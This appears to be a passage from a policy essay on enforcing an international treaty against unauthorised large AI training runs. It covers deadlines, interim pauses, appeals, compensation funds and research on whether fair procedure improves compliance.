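At the speed assumed so far, Company B's 20,000 chips perform just under 8 × 10^18 operations a second. Suppose a neighbouring government learns of the run the moment it starts and notifies State A at once, which is faster than any real government could manage. The run and the procedure in MIRI's draft treaty then proceed as follows:

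| Hours since the start | Operations so far | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 10^23 | Company B passes the draft's lower limit for further training of an existing model |
| 24 | 6.8 × 10^23 | Inspectors can enter, if the Council called for an inspection at once |
| 35 | 10^24 | Company B passes the limit for a new model |
| 36 | 1.03 × 10^24 | State A's deadline to acknowledge the notice |
| 105 | 3 × 10^24 | The run is complete |
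| 120 | 3 × 10^24 | State A's deadline to explain |

Scher and colleagues hope that these deadlines are short enough for governments to wait for a ruling before taking Protective Actions. In this case they are too long, because Company B passes the limit an hour before State A has to acknowledge the notice and finishes 15 hours before State A has to explain anything. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in seven hours, so even a one-day deadline would be too late.

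A challenge inspection is quicker because the host state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's call. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. They might catch someone carrying the model out on hard drives, but training can continue on the chips until the inspectors arrive. The draft's rule that chips stay off when the technical body lacks assurance about how they are being used would be a better basis for a pause.

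Wrongly pausing a training run during an appeal is easier to undo than wrongly letting it finish. An honest developer can resume a paused run from its last checkpoint and lose little except time, but once a model is finished, someone can copy it in minutes. This is a good reason to pause chips on fairly weak evidence, but not to confiscate them, because chips that are switched off cannot train anything, whoever owns them. If the run has already finished, pausing the chips achieves less, and the urgent step is to seal every copy of the model.

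### Penalties that wait and penalties that do not

Under Article 18 of Annex III to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a penalty against a mining contractor normally does not take effect until the contractor has had a chance to go to court. Emergency orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment are an exception and can halt operations immediately.

An AI treaty could treat a pause like an emergency order and the loss of chips like the loss of a contract. The weak point of this approach is the definition of an emergency. MIRI's draft presumes that an unauthorised training run is aimed at superintelligence, so a compliance body could call every order an emergency order.

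Under the Chicago Convention on aviation, the effect of an appeal depends instead on what the decision is about. Article 86, which ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces, suspends most decisions of the ICAO Council during an appeal. But a decision on whether an international airline is obeying the Convention stays in force unless the Council decides otherwise. This makes sense if the airline is putting passengers at risk. The flight ban in Article 87 may still have to wait until the appeal ends, however, because states must close their airspace only to an airline that has failed to follow a "final decision".

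The Council's decision against Russia over Flight MH17 concerns a state, so Russia's appeal suspends it. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, notes that it was the Council's first decision on the merits of any dispute. By ASIL's dates, Australia and the Netherlands waited more than three years for a ruling that the appeal then suspended. The delay is hard on the victims' families, but even an immediate ruling could not have prevented the 2014 missile strike. An unfinished training run is more like an airline still flying unsafe aircraft, because the danger could continue during an appeal.

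Russia also relies on Article 89, which preserves states' freedom of action in war or a declared national emergency. Pezzano argues that an aggressor cannot use this exception to benefit from a war it started, though that argument would be hard to apply to eastern Ukraine in 2014. A similar clause in an AI treaty might let State A end a pause by declaring an emergency, so drafters should ensure that any such clause does not cover interim measures.

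*Coercive Diplomacy in the Skies* (2022) describes the Convention's dispute procedure as ill-equipped for immediate threats to safety and trade, such as sudden airspace closures. When Qatar's neighbours closed their airspace to its aircraft in June 2017, ICAO arranged emergency routes outside that procedure within about two months. The Council had not ruled on the merits of Qatar's complaint when the governments ended the dispute in January 2021.

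Article 5(3) of the European Commission's 2026 regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before proceedings open if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission needs only a *prima facie* finding, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement at first sight. It can then keep a model off the EU market.

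Article 5(3) contains no time limit and no right to a hearing before the order. A general rule of EU product law probably provides some protection, because it requires a hearing and a prompt review after an urgent measure. EU competition law is stricter, since an interim order must specify how long it lasts.

Suing in the EU courts does not automatically suspend the order. To get it suspended, the provider must persuade a judge that its case is plausible, that it faces serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public's. Judges can act quickly. In July 2001 the Commission ordered the data company IMS Health to let competitors license its system for reporting drug sales, and a judge suspended the order within six weeks. A large AI developer might have more difficulty showing irreparable harm, because EU judges usually regard financial loss as repairable unless it threatens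 the company's survival.

Fines are easier to postpone. A company can usually give a bank guarantee instead of paying while its case is in court. It cannot use the delay to escape the fine, because the Commission's five-year period for collection stops running while a court has suspended payment.

MIRI's draft treaty doesn't suspend penalties during an appeal, because it gives states no way to appeal them. Under Article XII, governments should try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before Protective Actions, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A training run that takes 35 hours to pass the limit would nearly always qualify. The attacking state must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate if the action meets the treaty's requirements. The Council reviews the attack only afterwards,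 when it can at most punish the attacker.

### When the accused appeal to gain time

Suspending a penalty during an appeal can encourage people to appeal even when they expect to lose. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why appeals normally correct mistakes efficiently. The losing side often knows whether a decision was wrong, so letting it start the appeal makes use of that knowledge and means the higher tribunal has to review only some of the cases.

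Suppose the compliance body makes 100 findings and 10 of them are wrong. The wrongly accused win 80% of their appeals and the rightly accused win 10%. Winning is worth 100 units and appealing costs 30. On average, an appeal is then worth

wrongly accused: 0.8 × 100 − 30 = 50

rightly accused: 0.1 × 100 − 30 = −20

Only the 10 wrongly accused parties appeal. The judges correct eight of the mistakes, so errors fall from 10 to 2.

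Now suppose that the penalty waits for the appeal, and that the delay alone is worth 40 units to the accused, whoever wins:

wrongly accused: 0.8 × 100 + 40 − 30 = 90

rightly accused: 0.1 × 100 + 40 − 30 = 20

All 100 appeal. The judges still correct eight wrong findings, but they also overturn nine of the 90 correct ones. Errors rise to 2 + 9 = 11, more than the ten there would be if nobody could appeal. The judges also have ten times as many cases, which would probably slow them down and make delay worth even more.

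The two kinds of error are not equally bad. This system saves eight innocent parties and frees nine violators. Many people would accept that trade-off in a criminal court, but it is much harder to accept if each of the nine violators keeps a dangerous model.

Litigants respond to incentives like these. *The Economics of Appeals* (Hylton and Kim, 2026) models what a judgment costs each side while an appeal is pending, and concludes that losing defendants are biased towards appealing. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) reports that about three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, and attributes the excess of appeals partly to appellants not paying the other side's costs or the court's. Governments gained an indefinite delay by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body when it had no members.

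The example simplifies in several ways. Edward Schwartz, in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, questioned the result that only people with good cases appeal. He argued, in part, that if only the wrongly accused appealed, judges who knew this could overturn every finding without opening the file, and violators would soon start appealing too. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, did not find the criticism troubling. The judges in the model consider only what happened at the first hearing, and a treaty could require the same.

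The number of wrong findings may not stay at 10 either. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal makes the first decision-maker more careful. But the possibility of appeal could also make officials careless if they expect the appeal judges to catch their mistakes.

A treaty could remove the reward for delay by charging appellants who lose for what they gained from it. If an unsuccessful appellant had to pay 40 units, the rightly accused would pay 36 on average and end up 16 worse off by appealing. The wrongly accused would pay only 8 on average and would still appeal. If an operator kept renting out its chips, the judges could base the charge on the rent. Two more months with a secret model would be much harder to value, and Shavell warns that authorities often lack the information to set such charges well.

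Speeding up appeals is a better answer. In the example, the rightly accused gain from appealing only if the delay is worth more than 20 units to them, so cutting the length of appeals by more than half would probably stop them from appealing.

### Pauses that expire

For AI, it is best to delay the penalty until the appeal is decided but impose the pause immediately. The pause should stop only what it has to, so that it remains reversible. If the suspicious work was on the 10,000 rented chips, the other 10,000 can go on serving users, which halves the cost. Inspectors can seal the customer's model in encrypted storage instead of deleting it.

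A temporary order can outlast its justification. In June 1979, after a crash in Chicago killed 273 people, the American aviation regulator grounded the DC-10 and banned foreign DC-10s from American airspace without a hearing. European regulators let their airlines' DC-10s fly again that month, but the American ban lasted until July. An American court later ruled that the ban on foreign aircraft was unlawful.

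*Automatic expiry* would have forced the regulator to reconsider. Temporary emergency measures by the Seabed Authority's Secretary-General lapse after 90 days at most. An American court order issued without notice to the other side normally lapses after 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for a similar period without that side's consent. Ninety idle days would cost Company B $86 million in rent, so the shorter limit is better suited to AI.

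An AI treaty could let the monitors order a 72-hour pause, which would cost Company B about $2.9 million. A judge who is always on call would then hear the company by video and could extend the pause to 14 days in total. After that, Company B could use its chips again unless the compliance body had made a finding. If it had, the appeal judges would review the pause every two weeks and end it by the day they decided the case. Each extension should require new evidence or a test still in progress, because otherwise the body could penalize the company indefinitely by renewing its order.

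The duty judge is necessary because a run could finish before a registry had drawn the appeal panel. Article 290 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets up a comparable arrangement. The tribunal in Hamburg can make interim orders while the parties are still setting up an arbitral tribunal, which can later change or cancel those orders. The parties must have a chance to speak before an order is made. An AI treaty would have to relax that condition for the first 72 hours, since State A could otherwise delay the pause by arriving late.

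Under Article 292, a ship's home state can go to a tribunal if another state detains the ship and does not release it on payment of a reasonable bond, in cases where the Convention requires release. The home state must wait 10 days if the two states have not agreed on a tribunal. The tribunal decides only whether to release the ship and leaves guilt to the national courts. Company B could make a similar request to restart its chips with inspectors on site, long before the judges decided what the chips had been used for. A bond alone would be a poor guarantee, because it does nothing to contain a dangerous model. The company should also be able to apply without State A's permission, which a shipowner cannot do.

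An appeals body could also use a quick preliminary review to decide which penalties to delay until the appeal is decided. Shavell proposes letting losing parties ask judges for a cheap review of this kind instead of going straight to a full appeal. In one numerical example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000, and correcting a mistake is worth $250,000 to society. The review shows whether the appeal's chance of success is 10% or 90%. If the initial chance is 25%, the expected benefit of going straight to a full appeal is only $62,500, which is less than its cost. The review has an 18.75% chance of revealing a strong case, one with a 90% chance of success, and hearing that case would produce an expected net benefit of $225,000 − $100,000 = $125,000. The review's expected benefit is therefore about $23,400, slightly more than its cost.

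The duty judge could use such a review to suspend the penalty only for appeals with a reasonable chance of success. A violator with a hopeless case would then delay the penalty by a few days instead of two months. But the judge has to set a low bar, because a wrongly accused company may need the File and a rerun of its logs before its case looks strong.

### Compensation for wrongful orders

Expiry limits the damage from a mistaken pause, but the company still loses money. Articles XI and XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues provide no compensation, even for an attack that the Council later judges unnecessary. By contrast, Article 22 of Annex III to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the Seabed Authority liable for the actual damage that its wrongful acts cause, reduced if the contractor contributed to the damage.

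Courts often award much less than the victim lost. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Printeos* (2021) that the Commission owes interest when it has to repay a fine, but other losses are harder to recover. In 2001 the Commission blocked a merger between two electrical companies, Schneider and Legrand. A court annulled the decision, partly because the Commission had not clearly told Schneider about one of its objections. Schneider claimed €1.66 billion and received €50,000, because the judges attributed most of its loss to its own decision to sell Legrand when it did.

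Spain seized the tanker *Norstar* in 1998 at Italy's request, and the owner never got it back. More than twenty years later, in April 2019, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea ruled by 15 votes to 7 that Italy had violated the freedom of navigation (Collins, 2019, *The M/V “Norstar” Case (Panama v. Italy) (ITLOS)*). Panama, whose flag the ship flew, had claimed tens of millions of dollars and won $285,000 plus interest.

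A compensation fund could pay faster. In the earlier example with two independent checks, about one honest operator failed both for every nine violators. If that operator had 20,000 chips and lost them for 14 days, its lost rent would be

20,000 × $2 × 24 × 14 ≈ $13.4 million.

Spread over 10 million monitored chips, this comes to $1.34 per chip, compared with about $31,000 for a single H100. The true loss would be higher, because some customers would move to a competitor and not return. Even so, the cost of paying for honest mistakes is a weak objection to compensation. Governments might worry more that officials would hesitate to order an urgent pause if compensation for each mistake came out of their budget, which is a reason to finance the fund with a levy on chips.

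The fund would also need a rule for cases that nobody can settle. If Company B had to prove its innocence to be paid, it could lose its compensation because a disk failure destroyed the evidence. If the fund paid in full whenever a pause ended without a finding, some violators who hid their violations would be paid too. The fund could pay half the lost rent automatically when a pause expires, and the rest if the judges decide that the monitors had too little evidence to order the pause. It should pay nothing to an operator that destroyed its logs. An accuser that knowingly gave false information should repay the fund, much as an accuser that abuses a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention may have to pay for the inspection.

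Money can repair only some mistakes. If a government bombed Company B's data centre on the fourth day and inspectors then found A100s in the wreckage, the fund could replace the chips but could not bring back anyone killed in the strike.

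## Whether fair procedure makes an institution legitimate

Duty judges, neutral reruns and a compensation fund would take time and money under an AI treaty. People who favour such protections often argue that better compliance makes up for this, because states and companies more readily obey a body that treats them fairly. This argument has three premises: fair procedure makes people believe an institution is legitimate, this belief makes them comply, and states and companies behave like people in this respect.

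*Legitimacy* has two meanings. *Normative* legitimacy is an institution's right to rule, and *sociological* legitimacy is people's belief that it has that right. An institution can have one without the other. A compliance body could give State A a fair hearing and reach a correct finding while most of State A's citizens dismissed it as a tool of the United States. Another body could be accepted everywhere only because its mistakes had gone unnoticed. The argument about compliance depends only on sociological legitimacy.

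### The right to rule

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane set out an influential test of normative legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). In their view, an institution has the right to rule if it is morally justified in making rules and trying to get others to follow them. They don't require global democracy, which they consider out of reach for now. They also think state consent is not enough, because many governments don't represent their people.

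They ask instead for the continuing consent of democratic states. The institution must also not persistently violate basic human rights, must do more good than the available alternatives, and must keep to its own procedures and stated goals. Outsiders also need enough reliable information to judge whether it does.

By this test, the two-member Council in MIRI's draft treaty is open to challenge. Buchanan and Keohane think an institution's claim to legitimacy weakens if a much better alternative is available without unreasonable sacrifice, and the same Council with an independent appeal might be such an alternative. The Council's supporters could reply that no other institution is likely to stop superintelligence in time. The challenge therefore depends largely on whether the United States and China would join a treaty with an appeal, since the alternative isn't available if they refuse.

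The lawyers Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart observed in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005) that many international bodies now act much like government agencies, and that the usual checks on agencies (transparency, participation, reasoned decisions and review) were starting to spread to them. They distinguished three purposes for these checks: keeping officials faithful to the governments that appointed them, protecting the rights of those affected, and promoting democracy. A treaty designed only for the first might let the United States and China audit the monitors but give Company B no appeal. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart also acknowledged that these checks come largely from Western legal systems and may favour those who already have influence.

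If Company B has a right to a hearing before it loses 20,000 chips, that right doesn't depend on whether the hearing makes the company more likely to comply. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, likewise defend fair treatment by the police for its own social value, though they doubt it does much to reduce crime. Governments paying for an appeal body will still want to know whether it improves compliance.

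The international lawyer Thomas Franck tried to connect right and belief in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990). He wanted to explain why governments obey most international rules although no police force makes them. He argued that a rule exerts a "compliance pull" when governments believe that it came about, and operates, through the right process. The pull is stronger if the rule is clear, carries recognised marks of authority, treats like cases alike, and fits accepted rules about how to make rules. A limit of 10^24 operations is clear only if it specifies which operations count, and a veto for two members means that like cases will not always have the same outcome.

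Franck's theory is difficult to test with treaties alone. If the only evidence of a rule's pull is that governments obey it, the pull cannot explain why they obey. Researchers have to measure belief in a rule's legitimacy separately from obedience, and most who have done so studied individuals rather than governments.

### Whether fair treatment changes what people believe

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker ran laboratory experiments with American students. In one, which they ran with colleagues, students played rival advertising firms that went to trial after one was accused of using the other's ideas. Whether they won or lost, students thought the trial was fairer when each side had its own advocate than when a single investigator ran the case.

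*Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), a review of three decades of this research, describes another of their studies. Students compared several ways of settling imaginary conflicts, and the descriptions left out words such as "judge" and "lawyer" so that nobody would simply pick the familiar system. A strong majority considered the system with advocates the fairest. Later experiments found the same preference in European countries where judges lead the investigation.

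Thibaut and Walker explained this by separating control over the decision from control over the presentation of evidence. People who have to give up control over the decision still want to control how their evidence is presented, because they hope it will improve their chances. Later researchers, including the psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, thought that a chance to speak also shows people that the authority respects them. State A's right to address a board before a vote could therefore matter to its ambassador even if the votes were already certain.

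People also choose hearings when they can. In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its courts by sending smaller car-accident claims to a short, non-binding arbitration hearing. MacCoun and colleagues found that cases took longer to finish under the programme, because the share settled privately fell from 92% to 45%. Both sides rated telling their story as more important than winning. An AI compliance body that offered cheap hearings should probably expect to hold many more of them.

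The evidence is weaker for international organisations. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most read a sentence describing a good quality of the United Nations or the International Monetary Fund, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. A control group gave a rating without reading anything. The sentences raised average confidence as follows:

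| Quality described | Increase in confidence |
|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | 0.53 |
| Efficient decisions | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | 0.43 |
| Fair distribution of benefits | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | 0.37 |
| Equal say in decisions | 0.26 |

Equal say for members, the measure of fair procedure, had the smallest effect. When Dellmuth and colleagues analysed security, climate and economic organisations separately, it had no statistically significant effect in any of them. Equal say for members differs from a fair hearing for somebody the organisation accuses, so the result is more relevant to the Council's two vetoes than to an appeal. Reading a single sentence about an institution is also a weak substitute for years of experience with it.

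Given the efficiency result, an appeal long enough to make the compliance body look slow might lose as much public confidence as its fairness gained. This is another reason to decide cases in 60 days.

de Fine Licht, Agerberg and Esaiasson (2023), in *Det är inte över förrän det är över* (Swedish for "It isn't over until it's over"), studied what authorities can do after a decision, which is when an appeal takes place. They asked Swedish adults about school closures, and varied how the authorities announced and explained the decision, whether residents could respond to it, and whether the authorities tried to reduce the harm. Such steps could make the decision seem more legitimate, and this did not depend on how the authorities had reached it. A good appeal might therefore repair some of the damage from a poor first hearing. The residents, however, had only a chance to respond, and Company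 B would want a judge who could cancel the finding.

A hearing can also raise false hopes. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (*Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, 2014) found that people who have a say in a process expect to get what they want from it. If State A's government told its voters that the hearing had gone well, they might be angrier about losing than if there had been no hearing. In a study of political decisions, Esaiasson found that politicians gained acceptance by listening and explaining, but people who lost had trouble believing that anyone had listened.

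### Whether belief changes what people do

Tyler's study of Chicago is the classic evidence for the second premise. Researchers interviewed 1,575 residents in 1984 and 804 of them again a year later. Residents who had considered the police and courts fair were more likely to report obeying the law afterwards. MacCoun notes that this link was stronger than the one between residents' earlier obedience and their later opinions, which suggests that the opinions came first. But the study relied on residents' own accounts of their behaviour, mostly concerning everyday offences such as speeding and littering. Something else, such as a cautious temperament, could have influenced both their opinions and conduct.

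The political scientist James Gibson argued that Tyler had the order backwards, and that people who already accept an institution judge its procedures more kindly. Using an American survey from 1987, he found a correlation of 0.42 between seeing procedures as fair and seeing the institution as legitimate, and of 0.15 between legitimacy and accepting its decisions. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The direct link between fairness and acceptance was only 0.05. Tyler and a colleague replied that this is what a chain of causes would produce:

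0.42 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06.

MacCoun thinks the influence almost certainly runs both ways. Even if Tyler was right about the order, the calculation shows that little of the effect may reach the last step.

Fair procedure has an even smaller effect on whether people obey the law than on whether they accept a decision. Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians who had dealt with the police or courts. Trust in the authorities was linked to acceptance of the outcome with a strength of 0.46 and to compliance with a strength of 0.12. For fair treatment, the figures were 0.32 and 0.06. Tyler and Huo's explanation was that fear of punishment can also make people comply. Company B, for example, might hand over its chips because inspectors were at the door.

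Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, questioned whether fair procedures lead people to accept decisions. Of the 500 articles on procedural fairness they surveyed, only 52 reported experiments that changed the procedure itself, and only three of those measured whether people accepted the decision. Most of the others relied on people's own ratings of how fair a procedure was, and someone who dislikes a decision may rate a good procedure as unfair.

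They then ran 27 experiments of their own in Sweden. In some, they gave school classes about $290 on average to donate to Doctors Without Borders or spend on a party. The students voted directly, or elected representatives or an expert decided for them. The researchers sometimes made the procedure less fair, for example by forcing a second vote. Getting the preferred outcome generally affected acceptance of the decision about twice as much as the procedure did. In one experiment, 312 adults read about a ban on religious symbols in schools. Having a local referendum decide instead of officials raised acceptance by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while getting the preferred decision raised it by 0.40.

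These experiments concern policies that affect many people, whereas a finding against Company B is a decision about one party. Esaiasson and colleagues warn against assuming that results for one kind of decision apply to the other. But they also point out that several laboratory experiments on individual decisions found much larger effects for the outcome than for the procedure. The experimenters treated the outcome effect only as a check that the experiment was working.

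The best evidence for Tyler's side comes from a study by Lind and colleagues of litigants with something to lose. They were parties to civil cases in American federal courts in nine states, where either side could reject an arbitrator's award and demand a trial. Whether litigants accepted the award was more strongly linked to how fair the hearing seemed (0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). Company B would face a similar choice after a finding, so a fair first hearing might prevent some appeals under the treaty. But the study did not randomly assign litigants to fair and unfair hearings, and a litigant who already planned to reject an award might have judged the hearing harshly for that reason.

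Studies have repeatedly found that people who report fair treatment by the police also report more respect for them and more obedience to the law. Nagin and Telep object that it is much less clear whether a police force can produce more obedience by changing how its officers behave. *Procedural justice theory and the black box of causality*, a doctoral thesis, offers some evidence against this objection from randomised experiments, including a Scottish trial in which traffic police followed guidance on fair treatment. But the trial's evaluators reported that drivers who met these officers were less satisfied than drivers who met officers without the guidance, so better rules for officials do not always produce encounters that feel fairer.

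### Vietnamese firms and a draft safety rule

In *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig tested the argument on companies instead of individuals. They worked with Vietnam's chamber of commerce, which has close ties to the government, while officials were drafting a rule on hazardous chemicals. They randomly assigned 1,200 firms to three groups. One group saw a video about the chamber's work, a second received information about the draft rule, and a third received the same information and a chance to comment on the rule.

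About 13 months later, interviewers spoke to 830 of the firms again. The share agreeing that officials understood businesses like theirs well enough to regulate them had risen from 50% to 73% among firms that could comment, and from 52% to 69% among the others. The chance to comment thus added about 7 percentage points, and most of the increase occurred without it. Malesky and Taussig suspect that the firms had seen an unusually flattering picture of how the government makes rules.

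Safety experts then offered each firm a free inspection, and 38% of firms refused. Firms that had been able to comment were about 9 percentage points more likely to admit the experts. The control group complied with about 36% of the rule's relevant clauses, and firms that had been able to comment complied with 5.5 percentage points more. Giving firms information without a chance to comment had no clear effect on admission or compliance.

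The compliance figure needs care, because Malesky and Taussig counted every firm that refused inspection as breaking all the clauses. The firms that did let the experts in complied with 61% of them on average. If the extra firms that opened their doors were typical, they would have raised the measured average by

0.09 × 0.61 ≈ 5.5 percentage points,

which is the entire effect. The experiment may therefore show that consulted firms were more willing to admit inspectors, not that their factories were any safer. Malesky and Taussig tested their assumption. The result stays statistically significant if the firms that refused complied with up to 32% of the clauses, and it disappears at about 60%.

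Greater access would still help under an AI treaty. Inspectors who can look in Company B's racks don't have to rely on power readings or intercepted messages, and an honest company that lets them in can clear itself sooner.

The effect would probably be weaker on large AI developers, for several reasons. The Vietnamese firms commented on a future rule, and nobody accused them of breaking it. The inspectors came to give advice and promised not to pass on what they saw. The effect was also strongest among small and medium-sized firms, which usually have little influence over Vietnamese policy. A large AI company already talks to ministers, so an invitation to comment matters less to it. Such a company would also make its decisions through its lawyers and board. MacCoun mentions a study in which tax advisers cared about respectful treatment much as their clients did, but gave more weight to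 the result. An earlier study of business executives found only mixed support for the idea that fair treatment makes companies follow regulations.

### Why governments comply

Ministers and ambassadors can resent unfair treatment, but a government itself has no feelings. Fair procedure would therefore have to influence a government through these officials, its voters, or other governments.

Fair procedure is likely to have a weak effect on officials who see the compliance body as foreign. According to MacCoun, people care more about fair treatment in conflicts within their own group and more about the result in conflicts with outsiders. In a study of union members, those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society were no more willing to accept a supervisor's decision when the procedure was fair. Diplomats from rival states may feel even less that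 they and the people judging them belong to one community.

Research on voters is only indirect evidence about governments. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 to choose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. Overall, respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They also preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones, by about a quarter as much. But Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between the two. The survey did not cover hearings or appeals. Even if fair procedure won public support in both countries, their governments might not follow. American policy, for example, has favoured innovation over safety, although the survey found that Americans prefer safety.

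In *Equality Matters* (2012), Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman studied agreements between opposing sides in civil wars, which is closer to the conduct of states. They rated whether the negotiations had been open, representative, fair and voluntary, and compared these ratings with how long the agreements lasted. Fair negotiations tended to produce equal terms, and agreements with equal terms lasted longer, which accounted for the link between fair procedure and lasting peace. This suggests that a fair procedure would achieve little if the resulting terms were unequal, as they would be in a treaty that gives two states a veto. Their sample was small, though, and enemies who are ready for peace may find it easier both to negotiate fairly and to keep their promises.

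Scholars of treaties have long disagreed about whether a government's beliefs matter much. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that governments usually mean to keep the treaties they sign, and that most violations result from unclear rules, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change an economy. They recommended clarifying the rule and helping the government follow it, since sanctions are expensive and difficult to organise. Lawyers call this the management school.

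George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom gave the enforcement school's answer in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They suspected that governments mostly obey treaties because the treaties require little that they wouldn't have done anyway. They called an agreement deep if it makes governments act very differently from how they otherwise would. The deeper the agreement, the more a government can gain by cheating, so the heavier the punishment has to be.

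A ban on large training runs would be a very deep agreement, because governments might expect an enormous military or economic advantage from breaking it. High compliance with a looser text, such as the Council of Europe's AI treaty, would therefore be weak evidence that states would obey a ban. But the management school could easily be right about a particular case. State A may have too few engineers to supervise its data centres, or may honestly disagree about which operations count. A fair hearing helps the compliance body find out whether the government is confused or dishonest.

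Appeals can strengthen enforcement too, even if nobody's beliefs change. Suppose that an operator would gain 60 units by cheating and that the penalty is 100. The compliance body punishes 90% of violators, but it also wrongly punishes 40% of honest operators. Cheating then adds only 50 units to the average penalty:

(0.90 − 0.40) × 100 = 50.

Since that is less than the gain of 60, it pays to cheat. Now suppose that appeals cut the share of honest operators who are punished to 10%, and that a few violators escape as well, so that the body punishes 85% of them:

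(0.85 − 0.10) × 100 = 75.

Appeals strengthen the incentive to comply only if they mostly clear those who were wrongly penalized. The effect therefore depends on how accurate the appeals are, not on how fair they seem. It would apply even to a government that cares only about its own interests.

Fair procedure can also affect whether governments carry out a penalty. In the *Kadi* cases, European judges struck down an asset freeze because they distrusted the UN's listing procedure, which is much better evidence of this effect than any opinion survey. If State A lost its chips without a hearing, its trading partners might refuse to join sanctions, or their courts might stop them from joining.

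Even a fair procedure cannot guarantee the cooperation of a powerful state that objects to the rulings themselves. The United States had taken part in every stage of the WTO's dispute system and won many cases there, but it still blocked the appointment of appeal judges until none were left.

### Hearings that pacify without protecting

MacCoun worries that fair procedure can give authorities an easy way to make people accept bad outcomes, by treating them politely and letting them speak. He recounts a case in which lawyers had already agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff still wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair, after which she accepted the settlement.

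Nobody in the room was going to change the result because of what she said, even if the settlement was a good one and she was glad of the chance to speak. State A would be in the same position if it addressed the Council after the United States and China had privately agreed on the finding.

The Vietnamese experiment gives this worry some support. Of the firms invited to comment, 72% offered nothing specific enough to change the rule, and firms' comments led directly to only three changes. When Malesky and Taussig left out the firms that had made useful suggestions, the estimated effects of the invitation grew. They take this as evidence that being consulted matters in itself, apart from any improvement to the rule. A cynical regulator could also conclude that it can hold consultations and ignore the answers.

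A procedure that people consider fair may be less accurate. In Thibaut and Walker's experiments, people preferred advocates for the two sides to a neutral investigator, but the advocates presented a more biased selection of the facts. Company B might feel better treated if its own expert argued about the power readings for two days, but the judges would probably learn more from a neutral rerun of its logs. The treaty should provide for both, with the rerun funded first if money is short.

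*The limits of procedural justice* argues that police tactics for gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as tests of whether they work. A compliance body could usefully test its appeal judges with realistic mock cases that contain a known mistake, such as a misidentified chip. If the judges missed most of the mistakes, their hearings would offer little protection, even if participants were satisfied with them.

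Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, wants people affected by AI systems to have a "credible second look" from an impartial reviewer, but doubts that this can make up for an institution's lack of authority. His main example is the Oversight Board, a court-like body that Meta created to review its decisions about users' posts. Abiri argues that the Board's careful reasoning can improve those decisions but cannot justify Meta having so much power over public speech. He does not test public opinion, and he is mostly concerned with AI companies' power over their users, but his argument is also relevant to an AI treaty. A good appeal could correct the Council's mistakes about State A, but it would not justify letting two governments judge all the others.

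### What the studies can show about State A and Company B

Suppose that the judges uphold the finding after a fair appeal. Company B then has to hand over its chips, State A has to make sure that it does, and other governments have to decide whether to help if either refuses. The research bears on different parts of this:

| Kind of study | Company B | State A |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trials | How its staff might feel about a hearing | How its diplomats might feel, if their instructions left them any choice |
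| Studies of litigants | Whether it might accept a finding instead of appealing | Little, since a government has more ways to resist than a litigant |
| Field experiment with firms | Whether its managers might admit inspectors | Only whether its companies might cooperate |
| Surveys of the public | Little, unless customers or employees put pressure on it | Whether voters might object if the government defied the ruling |
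| Studies of negotiations | Nothing | Whether it might keep to terms that it helped to negotiate |

None of these studies involved an accused party with billions of dollars or national security at stake. When the stakes are that high, the outcome probably matters more and the procedure less. Company B also knows, or can find out, whether it trained the model. MacCoun describes an experiment in which people who had separate evidence that a defendant was innocent thought a conviction unfair no matter how good the trial was. An innocent Company B would probably react the same way to a wrong finding.

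A compliance body could gather better evidence from its own cases by choosing at random which operators get something extra, such as a call in which an engineer explains the alarm, and comparing how many in each group volunteer additional logs. It should not deny anybody a hearing for the sake of the experiment. To detect a difference as large as the one in Vietnam, where the chance to comment raised access by about 9 percentage points, it would need roughly 430 operators in each group. With about 109 alarms in every round of 10,000 checks, as in the earlier example, that would take eight rounds.
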